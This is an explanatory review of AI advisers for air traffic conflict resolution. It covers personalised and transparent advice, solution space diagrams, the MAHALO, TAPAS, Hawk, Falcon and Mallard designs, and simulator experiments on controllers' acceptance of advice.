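A system that copies a controller also copies the controller's mistakes. Kirwan and Flynn raised this problem in 2002, when Eurocontrol was developing a tool based on the strategies of controllers as a group. Westin, Borst and Hilburn accept in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) that it also applies to personalised advice. Suppose a controller nearly always turns aircraft to the right and tends to overlook slower traffic on that side. An adviser trained on those turns would propose another right turn when the controller had missed such traffic and most needed a second opinion.

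Kirwan and Flynn also saw a safety benefit, because controllers can more easily tell that something is wrong with a system that normally behaves as they would. This helps when a failure produces strange advice, but if the system has the wrong altitude for an aircraft and still proposes the controller's usual turn, the controller has less reason to check.

A familiar solution can also mislead a controller about the reasoning behind it. A controller may prefer right turns because they keep aircraft away from a busy neighbouring sector, while a model trained on those turns may have learned only the pattern. If the busy traffic moves to the other side, the controller will change strategy, but the model may keep suggesting right turns. Westin warns that personalisation can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs.

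Teamwork is another difficulty, because a controller who takes over traffic must understand what the previous controller was doing and why. Training therefore tries to make working styles more alike, while a personalised adviser would preserve the differences. For example, a controller who usually leaves 10 miles between crossing aircraft might take over a sector in which the adviser has set up every crossing at 7 miles. But controllers already differ without an adviser, so personalisation would mostly prolong an existing problem.

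Developers also have to decide what counts as a match. Westin found that controllers were fairly consistent in broad strategy, such as whether to pass behind or in front, but inconsistent in the direction and exact size of the turn. An adviser could therefore match a controller's strategy and still propose a turn the controller dislikes.

### Reducing conformance as trust grows

Westin and colleagues suggested in 2015 that conformance could be temporary. A new adviser would begin by closely matching each controller's habits. As the controller came to trust and use it, it would gradually move its advice away from those habits and towards better solutions, acting as a kind of trainer. A controller who usually leaves 10 miles would first see 20-degree turns for conflicts like the one between A and B. Later the adviser might propose 18 degrees, and eventually 15.

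The proposal is a hypothesis that does not specify how much trust is enough or how quickly the advice should change. It also depends on trust in familiar advice carrying over to unfamiliar advice. A controller who has accepted 200 familiar turns has learned that the system's advice usually matches their own judgment, which is weak evidence that the advice will be right when it differs.

Explaining the change would help, and MAHALO's guideline 2.13 recommends it. Westin, Hilburn and colleagues (2020) argue in *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control* that a system can do this if it knows the controller's preference. For A and B, the explanation might read: "15 degrees instead of your usual 20. Shorter route, no other traffic within 20 miles." The system would then use the record of the controller's habits to explain unfamiliar advice as well as to produce familiar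 advice.

### Four combinations of conformance and transparency

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* (Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, 2022) presents four combinations of conformance and transparency as a hypothesis, before MAHALO's full results were available. In the examples below, the controller would turn aircraft A 20 degrees right.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
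|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid AI": 15 degrees left, with no reason | "Peculiar AI": 15 degrees left, with a reason the controller understands |
| High conformance | "Confusing AI": 20 degrees right, with no reason | "Perfect AI": 20 degrees right, with a reason the controller understands |

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) expected transparency to help more when the system's solution differs from the human's (moving the advice from "stupid" to "peculiar") than when the two match (moving it from "confusing" to "perfect").

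The scheme does not account for the quality of the advice. The team describes a high-conformance system as "doing the right thing" and a low-conformance system as doing "a strange thing", so "right" in practice means what the controller would have done. A "stupid" adviser could have found a better turn than the controller's, and a "perfect" one could clearly explain a mistake it shares with the controller. Designers may be able to use the scheme to predict how controllers will react to an advisory, but not to judge whether that reaction is correct.

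### Three levels of agent transparency

The US Army Research Laboratory developed the best-known model of what a transparent system should show to people who work with robots and planning software. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts the model from Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. The system gives information about itself that corresponds to each level. The table applies the model to the advisory to turn aircraft A 15 degrees right.

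| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, goals and proposed action | "Conflict with B. Turn A right 15 degrees to keep 7 miles." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it considered | "Passes behind B. Needs only one clearance. A left turn would cross ahead of B." |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, with the uncertainty | "Closest approach 7.4 miles in 4.4 minutes. Only 4.4 miles if the turn comes two minutes late." |

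Each level of awareness in Endsley's theory builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. In an urgent situation, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. This supports MAHALO's advice to show a busy controller the resulting separation and little else.

Leaving out the reasons can, however, hide errors from the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which extends the model, describes a system that plans around three constraints when the operator knows that one of them no longer matters. The operator can correct the plan only if the system lists the constraints. In air traffic control, an adviser might route aircraft A around a military area that the controller knows has just reopened. The proposed turn and the predicted separation would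 both look fine, but A would fly extra miles unnecessarily. The 2018 paper also adds communication from the operator to the system, so that the operator can tell it to ignore a constraint.

More information takes longer to read, so Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise unless the system also saves the operator work. Projections are a promising way to do this, since the software can calculate the effect of a late turn much faster than a controller can.

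Researchers still use the three levels but sometimes divide information among them differently. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) puts goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put both at level 1. Experiments on "level 2 transparency" can therefore use quite different displays, and readers can't tell from the label alone what the operators saw. The 2025 paper also suggests that level 1 may be enough in very familiar tasks, because people can infer the rest.

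### Showing the problem instead of the model

*Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) traces ecological interface design from its start in process control to its later use for vehicles and air traffic. The designer works out which physical laws and procedures limit the operator's actions and draws those limits on the screen. For an air traffic controller, these limits include the separation minimum, the movement of other traffic and the speeds an aircraft can fly.

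This approach doesn't require explaining a neural network, because the display would look the same whether the advice came from a network, a set of rules or a colleague. MAHALO describes such a display as common ground between the human and the machine, since it shows where both can act safely. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, apply the approach to checking automated advice, because unreliable data can lead an algorithm to a bad solution. But if the display uses the same wrong position for B as the adviser does, it will also show the bad turn as safe.

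Bonelli and colleagues separate "domain transparency", which shows the limits of the traffic problem, from "agent transparency", which gives the system's reason for a solution. An ecological display provides domain transparency. It can show that right turns of 15 and 20 degrees are both safe for aircraft A, but not why the system chose 15. To give that reason, the designer has to add an explanation.

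### How to construct the solution space diagram

The solution space diagram applies ecological interface design to conflicts between aircraft. *Visualization of Pairwise Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (van Paassen, 2013) presents this kind of display as a response to controllers' workload, the main limit on how much traffic the airspace can handle. The construction below follows the outline in *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2011) and uses the conflict from the background section. Aircraft A is at (0, 0) and flies north, aircraft B is at (40, 40) and flies west, and both fly at 8 miles a minute.

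The protected zone is a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and A must stay outside it. A is √(40² + 40²) ≈ 56.6 miles from B.

**Find the dangerous relative velocities.** Imagine that B stands still and A moves with its velocity relative to B:

w = v_A − v_B = (0, 8) − (−8, 0) = (8, 8)

Two lines from A just touch the circle. Each makes an angle θ with the line from A to B, where sin θ = 5/56.6, so θ ≈ 5.1 degrees. B lies to the north-east, at 45 degrees, so the two lines point at about 40 and 50 degrees. If w points between them, A will enter the protected zone. Here w points at exactly 45 degrees, straight at B, so A will enter it.

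A controller can instruct a pilot to fly a heading and speed, but not a relative velocity, so the dangerous relative velocities must be converted to velocities for A. Since v_A = w + v_B, adding B's velocity to every dangerous w gives every dangerous velocity for A. On a graph of velocities, this moves the wedge 8 miles a minute to the west, forming a triangular forbidden region with its tip at B's velocity.

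Two circles mark A's lowest and highest speeds. The ring between them contains every velocity available to A, and the part of the ring outside the forbidden region is the solution space.

At A's present speed, a right turn of h degrees makes w point to 45 + h/2 degrees. The turn is unsafe if h/2 is smaller than 5.1 degrees, so the forbidden headings run from about 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. An advisory for 10 degrees right would appear just inside the forbidden region, and advisories for 15 and 20 degrees outside it.

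The diagram also shows the effect of changing speed. If A stays on its northerly heading, it has to fly below about 400 knots or above about 575 to avoid the conflict. If A can fly only between 440 and 500 knots, changing speed alone will not solve the conflict, but slowing to 440 knots reduces the necessary right turn to about 6 degrees. Waiting makes the forbidden region wider. After two minutes the aircraft are 34 miles apart, and at 480 knots the forbidden headings extend 17 degrees to each side.

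Each additional aircraft adds another forbidden region, and a safe velocity must lie outside all of them. This basic version assumes that the aircraft are at the same level, that A changes course instantly and that the others hold their heading and speed. If B is about to turn, the diagram will be wrong unless the software accounts for B's flight plan.

Designers can draw the same information as a heading band or as triangles. The band shows only the forbidden headings at the selected speed, so the controller has to scroll through the speeds to see the rest. The triangles show all speeds at once and make it easier to tell which aircraft causes which forbidden region, but they add clutter.

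Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) report in *Solution space path planning* that the Maastricht control centre introduced a display based on this idea in 2024. They point out that such displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient, because controllers may choose a safe solution that is far from the best one. They also distinguish between a method whose steps people can inspect and one that users understand. The geometry makes the diagram easy to inspect, but only tests with controllers can show whether they understand it.

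### Whether transparency should raise acceptance

The researchers behind these theories started with different problems, which affects how they view a rejected advisory. Westin and his colleagues started with controllers who rejected useful tools, so they treat higher acceptance as progress. Their 2022 paper lists acceptance, understanding and trust among the aims of transparency research. Cocchioni and colleagues also describe transparency as a way to increase acceptance, although they warn in one of their guidelines that it may reduce it.

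Chen and colleagues were concerned with operators who trust a system too much as well as those who trust it too little. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. Their aim is for operators to accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad, and total acceptance can go either way as a result. Suppose that 80 of 100 advisories are good and 20 are bad, and that two displays produce these invented results:

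| | Display without reasons | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Bad advisories accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 2 |
| All advisories accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 78 |

The transparent display helps operators judge advice much better, yet they accept it slightly less often. If the adviser never made mistakes, the same improvement in judgement would raise acceptance. The effect of transparency on acceptance therefore depends on how good the advice is.

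Ecological interface design adds a complication, because a display that shows every safe turn also helps controllers find their own solutions. A controller may see that a 15-degree turn is safe for aircraft A and still choose 20 degrees. Chen and colleagues classify rejecting accurate advice as a failure to use the system properly, but their scheme covers only cases in which the operator then does something wrong. When a conflict has several good solutions, rejecting one for another may add only a little distance to the flight.

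An experiment in which every advisory is safe can show what makes controllers accept advice, but not whether transparency helps them reject bad advice.

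## How prototype advisers compute their advice

Prototype advisers compute their advice in three main ways. Some imitate solutions that people have already chosen, some learn by trial and error in a simulator, and some search through possible plans using rules or a formula that scores each plan. The method determines how much data a developer needs, how predictable the advice is and what reasons the display can show for it.

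### Imitating one person's solutions

van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, built models that predict how a particular person will solve a conflict. Their participants were twelve university staff and students, not professional controllers. Each controlled simulated traffic for 80 minutes, in four runs with ten conflicts each. Whenever a participant gave a command, the simulator saved it together with an image of that aircraft's solution space diagram.

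The models are convolutional neural networks, which suit images. The software first rotates the diagram so that the aircraft's current heading points up, and cuts off the lower half because aircraft rarely turn by more than 90 degrees. Small filters, each two pixels by two, then slide across the image and respond to simple features such as edges and corners. Later layers combine these into larger shapes. The last layer gives each possible answer j a score z and converts the scores to probabilities:

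p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Three networks predict the type of command (a new heading, a new speed or a direct route to a waypoint), its direction and its size. Training adjusts each network until it gives a high probability to what the person chose.

The researchers trained the networks on each person's first three runs and tested them on the fourth. They did not rely on plain accuracy, which can mislead. If someone changes the heading in 95% of conflicts, a model that always answers "heading" is 95% accurate but has learned nothing about when that person changes the speed. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

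MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The personal models averaged 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type. If left and right turns are equally common and the model is wrong equally often on each, a score of 0.76 means that 88 of 100 predictions are correct.

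Personal models scored 0.08 higher on average than general models trained on a mixture of everyone's data. The largest gain was 0.20, but for two of the twelve people the personal model scored the same or lower. The models also scored higher for more consistent people (a correlation of 0.75).

In the comparison, both kinds of model trained on the same number of examples, which isolates the effect of personal data. But a developer building a general model would use everyone's data, about twelve times as much, so the experiment doesn't show whether a personal model would still be better in practice. More data would probably have helped both kinds, since the networks often scored above 0.95 on their training examples and much lower on new ones.

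Some of the errors arose because the diagram shows only the present situation. A few participants planned several steps ahead and briefly turned an aircraft towards a distant conflict to escape a near one. The network's training data therefore includes turns into a forbidden region that nothing in the diagram explains.

### MAHALO's personal and group models

MAHALO applied the same approach to professional controllers. Its network takes a 128-by-64-pixel solution space image and chooses among 16 classes of turn. According to Westin and colleagues' 2022 report on the trials, each class spans five degrees, up to 45 degrees left or right, except that turns of 1 to 10 degrees form a single class.

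For aircraft A, every right turn in the 1-to-10-degree class leaves less than 5 miles of separation. Right turns in the next class, 11 to 15 degrees, leave between 5.4 and 7.4 miles. A model that predicts only the class can't distinguish a controller who prefers 6 miles from one who prefers 7, even though separation distance is the preference that MAHALO's guidelines recommend modelling.

For the training data, each controller solved 36 conflicts, made up of six traffic scenes repeated six times in rotated versions that were hard to recognise. This gave just over two examples per class for each controller. The group model had 720 examples for the first simulation, in Italy, and 1,296 for the second, in Sweden, because the team added the Italian data to the Swedish. This was enough for the group models to perform adequately, but the personal networks did not learn reliably.

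The MAHALO team therefore looked for consistent patterns in each controller's repeated solutions and built 34 personal models from those patterns. A few controllers were highly consistent and turned the same aircraft behind the other every time. Most varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn and the resulting separation, so their personal models summarised six quite different solutions to each conflict. The trials can show how controllers respond to advice designed to look familiar, but they do not show that a network can learn to produce such advice.

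Advances in machine learning since 2022 do not provide more examples of how one controller works. Another option is to imitate common practice. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes Eurocontrol researchers who train models on controllers' current practice to propose conflict-free trajectories, also in the hope that controllers will accept them. Data from a whole centre are much easier to collect than data from one controller, but the advice is closer to a group advisory than a personal one.

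### MAHALO's optimised model

The optimised advisories came from a conventional geometric method, the modified voltage potential, and used no data from controllers. A learning agent adjusted the method's settings. The method treats aircraft as electric charges of the same sign, which repel each other, and the destination as an opposite charge, which attracts them. It calculates a heading from these forces.

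The agent used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in situation s, and corrects the estimate after each trial:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how heavily later rewards count. In MAHALO, the agent mainly adjusted the separation distance to aim for and how far ahead to act. The team rewarded it for avoiding losses of separation and for keeping aircraft close to their routes.

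This division of labour makes the advice fairly easy to inspect. Once the agent has chosen the settings, the geometric method gives the same heading for the same traffic, and the display can show the target separation.

But "optimised" meant different things in the two simulations, because the team gave the agent different options. In Italy the advisories aimed for 6.6 and 7.7 miles in the two test conflicts and appeared 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden they aimed for 10.7 and 10.5 miles and appeared after about 90 seconds or more. If aircraft A turned at once, it would need to turn right by about 13 degrees for a target of 6.6 miles and about 22 degrees for 10.7 miles, so a controller could easily like one advisory and dislike the other.

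In *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) describe a second MAHALO agent, which chose among six headings directly from the image. It first learned from a conventional algorithm's solutions, then improved by trial and error. They also planned a hybrid that would compromise between the optimised and personal solutions. The trials used the simpler agent that adjusted the geometric method.

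All the image-based models share two gaps. The solution space diagram shows headings and speeds but not altitude, although Nunes and colleagues call altitude changes the most common way to resolve en-route conflicts. It also shows how to avoid the other aircraft but not when to turn back towards the route. The trials were simplified too. The team could calculate every advisory in advance, so computing speed did not matter. MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* page says that the simulator could model wind and pilot delays, but that the team left out some of its features to keep the experiment controlled.

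### Learning by trial and error in TAPAS

The TAPAS project built both the Spanish conflict prototype that Valle and colleagues described in 2022 and an adviser for traffic flow. The day before the flights, flow managers look for hotspots, which are sectors where planned traffic exceeds capacity. TAPAS set the limit at 110% of capacity, so a sector with a capacity of 40 flights an hour becomes a hotspot above 44.

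The flow adviser runs one software agent for each flight. It simulates a whole day in ten-minute steps, and at each step an agent can add up to ten minutes of ground delay, until the flight's total delay reaches a maximum. Each agent considers the demand in every sector its flight will cross and chooses the delay using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q for situations too numerous to list. The team trained the network on Spanish flight plans, sector capacities and past traffic restrictions from 2019.

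Flow managers usually treat one overloaded sector at a time, whereas the agents work on all of them together. This may produce better solutions, but it makes them harder to change one part at a time. Delaying one flight by eight minutes may be useful only because the agents have also delayed five others, so an operator who rejects one delay may undo the benefit of the rest.

To explain the delays, the team trained a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a series of simple tests, such as whether demand in a sector exceeds a certain number, that leads to an answer. For each flight, the tree shows which factors favoured the chosen delay and which would have favoured another. People can follow this explanation, but it describes how the tree reached its answer. If the network reached a different answer, or the same answer for different reasons, the explanation may be plausible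 but wrong. A developer needs to measure how often the two agree, especially on unusual flights, where operators are most likely to ask for reasons.

The conflict adviser learns differently. It treats the traffic as a graph, a network of points and links, so that its choice for one aircraft can account for others around it. Every 30 seconds it receives new radar tracks and flight plans and selects actions for the aircraft in conflict. An action can be a turn of 10 or 20 degrees, a small change of level, a speed change of 7 knots or a direct route to a waypoint. One 7-knot change would do little for aircraft A, which would have to slow from 480 knots to about 400 to avoid B without turning. A separate component then checks whether each aircraft follows the advised path.

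The team trained the conflict adviser on a year of traffic in the Barcelona en-route sectors, including the clearances that controllers gave, and then used it in trials on two sectors of the Madrid centre. This is a useful test of whether the training carries over to other airspace, although both centres belong to the same national system and all the data came from 2019.

Reinforcement learning agents that are free to choose any heading or speed often make a stream of tiny corrections, as Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. These corrections are impractical as spoken instructions because a pilot can't follow a new heading every few seconds. One remedy is to add the small changes together and issue them as a single instruction.

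### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built Hawk and Falcon without training a neural network on controllers' decisions.

Hawk works through a decision tree that its developers wrote from interviews, training materials and discussions with instructors. One set of rules maintains safety and resolves conflicts, and another shortens the route and reduces the time an aircraft spends below its cruising level. When two aircraft have to pass through each other's levels, Hawk can turn both slightly so that they separate sideways before one climbs and the other descends.

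Falcon describes each aircraft's planned path as a list of waypoints with a level at each. It uses an evolutionary strategy, which generates random variations of these plans, scores them for safety and efficiency, and concentrates the next round of variations around the better ones. Falcon rejects any plan in which an aircraft does not leave the sector at its agreed level.

Carvell and colleagues report that Hawk scored better than Falcon for controlling technique in January 2025, because Hawk's rules came from controllers. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over tidy, repeatable ones, but its coordination was perfect.

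### Testing agents as trainee controllers

Carvell and colleagues tested both agents with Machine Basic Training, their version of the NATS basic course. They rebuilt the course exercises in a computer model of the airspace and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what an agent could fairly be asked to do. They did not grade communication, because the agents send instructions directly to the simulator, and they left human factors for later work.

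Developers have access to about 30 practice exercises but not to the test exercises, just as trainees do not see their examination in advance. An agent controls three test exercises for half an hour each while an instructor watches, grades each competency on a four-point scale and writes a report. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. A small isolated error rarely leads to a fail, but a repeated flaw in technique can.

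| Satisfactory? | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In January, Hawk missed agreed exit levels and made short-term plans that did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers used the written reports to revise its rules so that it would detect conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and give exit levels more priority. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, since the developers worked from detailed comments on a small set of exercises.

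Human grading is useful only if instructors agree with each other. To check this, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour recordings, some of human trainees and some of agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings and seven judges scoring at random would average about 0.14. The instructors therefore shared a standard but applied it with some variation. They were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people.

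The simulator also has to reproduce the exercises faithfully. When the team replayed trainees' clearances in it, aircraft ended up on average within about a quarter of a mile of their recorded positions. In each exercise, fewer than 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the limits that instructors had suggested, and the team checked those aircraft by hand.

### Ensuring separation

Hawk failed on safety even though its assessors noted that it had kept all aircraft apart. The course also requires controllers to ensure separation with fail-safe clearances, which keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions.

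Suppose an agent plans to leave aircraft A and B on their headings for two minutes and then turn A right by 20 degrees. If the plan works, the aircraft pass 5.9 miles apart, which breaks no rule. But if the radio fails before the agent gives the turn instruction, they collide. An immediate 15-degree turn would leave them 7.4 miles apart and need no further instruction to keep them separated.

Counting losses of separation would miss this difference, and a short test would produce too few to estimate their rate. Three half-hour runs without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to two losses an hour. Instructors can learn more from the same 90 minutes because they judge every clearance, including those that happened to turn out well.

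Any agent that can send commands to the simulator can take the assessment, including a language model, but the 2025 rounds included only Hawk and Falcon. Carvell and colleagues note that language models have done well in written medical and legal examinations. Such examinations do not test whether a system can keep 15 moving aircraft apart for half an hour. A language model could also have a smaller role in an adviser, such as putting a calculated solution into words, while conventional software checks the separation between aircraft.

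### Searching for a safe path

Solution space path planning, which Zou and colleagues published in 2026, uses the geometry of the solution space to calculate a whole route. It can plan up to five turning points and bring the aircraft back to its exit, whereas MAHALO's image-based networks choose only the next turn.

The algorithm builds on A*, a standard method for finding routes:

1. From the aircraft's position, it finds every point on a grid that the aircraft could reach in a straight line without a conflict. The turn must not exceed 60 degrees, and turning points must be at least 10 miles apart.
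2. For each reachable point n, it adds the flight time so far, g(n), to an estimate of the time remaining, h(n), which gives f(n) = g(n) + h(n).
3. It moves to the point with the smallest f and repeats the process until it reaches the exit or runs out of turning points.

The researchers tested the method on random traffic in a Dutch sector, with 20 aircraft at the same level and sometimes a closed area in the middle. The fastest version found a safe path for 98.95% of the aircraft and took 3 milliseconds per aircraft on a laptop. The most thorough version reached 99.65% but took 216 milliseconds. The fastest version was quick enough for a controller to drag an aircraft's route across the screen and see the safe options change immediately. Allowing five turning points instead of one raised the success rate of one fast version from about 94% to 99.6%.

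The algorithm found paths for 98.95% of the 2,000 aircraft in the test, leaving about 21 without one. The traffic was deliberately extreme, and real controllers could have changed the aircraft's flight levels, which the algorithm does not do. It plans one aircraft at a time and treats the paths already planned as fixed, so the order of planning can affect which aircraft get a safe route. It also assumes constant speeds, instant turns and no uncertainty about where aircraft will fly.

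In its basic form, the algorithm minimises delay and may bring aircraft close to the 5-mile limit. Zou and colleagues therefore tested a second cost formula, in which w is a weight between 0 and 1:

cost = w × (delay / maximum delay) + (1 − w) × (minimum separation / actual separation)

In this example, which uses invented delays and a maximum delay of 300 seconds, aircraft A has two possible paths. The first delays A by 10 seconds and passes B at 5.4 miles, and the second delays A by 25 seconds and passes B at 9.8 miles. If only delay counts (w = 1), the algorithm chooses the first path. With w = 0.8, the costs are about 0.21 for the first path and 0.17 for the second, so it chooses the second.

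Zou and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust the weight, which would offer limited personalisation without needing a record of anyone's past solutions. A controller who likes wide margins could shift the weight towards separation, and a developer could test the full range of settings beforehand. Adjusting the weight would not capture a habit such as always moving the slower aircraft.

### Simulating each plan before advising it

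Kent and colleagues' Future Capabilities Agent, called Mallard, addresses the weakness that Hawk's assessors found. Before it accepts a plan, it simulates the plan under different winds, with pilots who respond slowly, and with 15 minutes of lost radio contact. A plan that relies on a later instruction to keep two aircraft apart fails the radio test. In the earlier example, Mallard would reject the plan to wait two minutes before turning A.

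Mallard is designed for future airspace in which aircraft follow satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side. The outer lanes are 7 miles apart, so aircraft in different outer lanes remain at least 5 miles apart if each stays within 1 mile of its lane. This leaves no margin. The navigation standard requires that accuracy for only 95% of the flight time, so somebody still has to watch for aircraft that drift.

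The lanes reduce the number of possible actions, since Mallard can choose a lane, level or speed without considering every heading. It starts with the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates up to an hour ahead. It sorts each conflict it finds into one of 36 types, based on the aircraft's relative climb or descent, direction and speed. Each type has a ranked list of standard solutions taken from expert practice. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the preferred solution is usually to move each into a side lane.

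Mallard inserts the solution into the plans and simulates the whole sector again, because moving two aircraft apart may bring one of them close to a third. If a new conflict appears, it tries to solve that too, up to three in a chain. If the chain doesn't work, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list. With five solutions for each conflict, there are at most 125 chains of three. Once Mallard has moved an aircraft right, it can't move that aircraft left until the original conflict has passed, which stops it from alternating between two incompatible solutions.

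The search stops at the first safe plan it finds, which may not be the most efficient. Plans use conditions such as "rejoin the route when the aircraft have passed each other" instead of clock times, so they remain valid if the wind delays one of the aircraft.

Mallard's developers have tried it on only a few training exercises, where it resolved conflicts without causing new ones. It has no grades from the full assessment, so its safety advantage over Hawk is only a prediction from its design. It also assumes that pilots comply and that there is no severe weather, and it can suggest only manoeuvres on its list.

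### How the designs compare

| Design | What it needs | Predictability | Reasons a display can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal network | Many solved conflicts from each person | The same image gives the same answer, but a small change can produce a different class of turn | The traffic limits, but not why the person prefers the turn |
| MAHALO's optimised model | Simulated traffic and a reward formula | Fixed calculation once the agent has chosen the settings | The target separation and look-ahead time |
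| TAPAS flow adviser | A long record of flights and restrictions | One flight's delay depends on many others | Factors from an imitating decision tree |
| Hawk | Expert knowledge | High, because it follows written rules | The rule that applied |
| Falcon | A traffic model and a scoring formula | Lower, because the search uses random variation | The score of the plan |
| Solution space path planning | Flight plans and a cost formula | The same traffic and planning order give the same path | The blocked areas and the search steps |
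| Mallard | Expert solutions and an accurate simulator | High, except where a random simulation decides a close case | The type of conflict, the solution chosen and the simulated outcome |

The 2025 and 2026 designs in this table all rely on rules or search. Carvell and colleagues note that Eurocontrol's ARGOS prototype, which they consider the system closest to automating controllers' decisions, also uses conventional rules of thumb. This seems a sensible choice for advice to one sector. The geometry of a conflict is already known exactly, so a developer gains little by training a network to learn it from examples. Learning is more useful for what nobody has written down, such as how individual controllers weigh distance against margin.

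Experts have to write and maintain the rules, and a standard solution may be wrong in a situation they did not foresee. A readable rule helps only if the controller has time to read it. Kent and colleagues plan to keep Mallard's full reasoning for training and review, and to show working controllers only proposed paths, clearances ready to issue and conflict alerts.

An adviser's fallback behaviour matters most in hard conflicts, because that is when the controller is busiest. If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controllers, and its developers count this as a failure. In the path-planning tests, an aircraft without a safe path continued on its direct route and the software marked it as failed. That is adequate in an experiment, but a working adviser would have to tell the controller clearly and early that it had found no safe path. It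 could run the slower version of the algorithm as a second attempt. The probabilities from a classifier such as MAHALO's network always add up to 1, so it will recommend some turn even when every turn is unsafe, unless other software checks the result.

### What tests without controllers leave out

A prediction score treats a controller's past choice as the correct answer. If a model proposes a 15-degree turn and the controller once chose 20, the proposal counts as an error, even though both turns are safe and the controller might accept either. A model can also score well by reproducing a poor decision. A high MCC is therefore evidence of conformance, and a developer needs separate evidence of safety and acceptance.

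Recorded data also come from controllers who had no adviser. Once they have one, they may leave conflicts until an advisory appears or choose different solutions because the screen suggests them. The traffic then develops differently, and may produce situations that are not in the records used to train the model. Retraining on new records would create another problem, because some of the solutions recorded as the controllers' would have come from the adviser.

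Simulators that assume perfect compliance and steady winds make all the designs look better than they would in service. Developers can partly correct this by adding realistic delays, errors and missing data, as Mallard's design does for some of these. They can't simulate as confidently how a tired controller will respond to an advisory that arrives during a radio call. They can use recorded traffic to count how often an adviser makes an error, such as proposing a 10-degree turn that leaves A and B 4.9 miles apart, but they need a trial with controllers to measure how often controllers accept the bad advice.

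## Simulator experiments on personalised advice

Three studies by the same core team, published between 2013 and 2022, tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions. MUFASA found a clear benefit among controllers in Ireland. A follow-up in Sweden in 2015 examined the reasons for the results but was too small to confirm the benefit. In MAHALO's 2022 trials in Italy and Sweden, the results varied from one conflict to the next. None of the studies included deliberately bad advice, so they measure only acceptance.

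### How MUFASA disguised controllers' own solutions

MUFASA began with small pilot trials. *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* (Borst, Westin and Hilburn, 2012) compared three retired controllers with two aerospace students, all using a solution space diagram. The students kept every aircraft apart, while the controllers lost separation in half of their scenarios. The controllers were sceptical of the diagram and seemed to rely on their own judgement. They also had a lower-resolution screen than the students, which made distances harder to judge, so the comparison is only suggestive.

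For the main experiment, the team needed advice that matched each controller's style. No software could guarantee this, so they used recordings. Westin's 2017 thesis gives the full account. Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part, with an average of two and a half years' experience. Twelve were working en-route controllers, three were en-route trainees near the end of training, and one worked in a tower.

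Participants controlled two-minute scenes that ran at four times normal speed. In each scene, up to 14 aircraft flew through a square sector at the same level. Each scene contained one planned conflict, which participants could solve by changing an aircraft's heading, speed or both. In the first week they worked without advice. The team made four versions of each scene by rotating the map and renaming the exit points, so the same conflict came up four times but looked different each time.

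Two weeks later the controllers returned, and what appeared to be an automated system proposed a solution to each conflict. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The rest repeated a colleague's different solution to the same conflict, for example moving the other aircraft. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised any of the solutions as their own.

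| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Westin and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2013.

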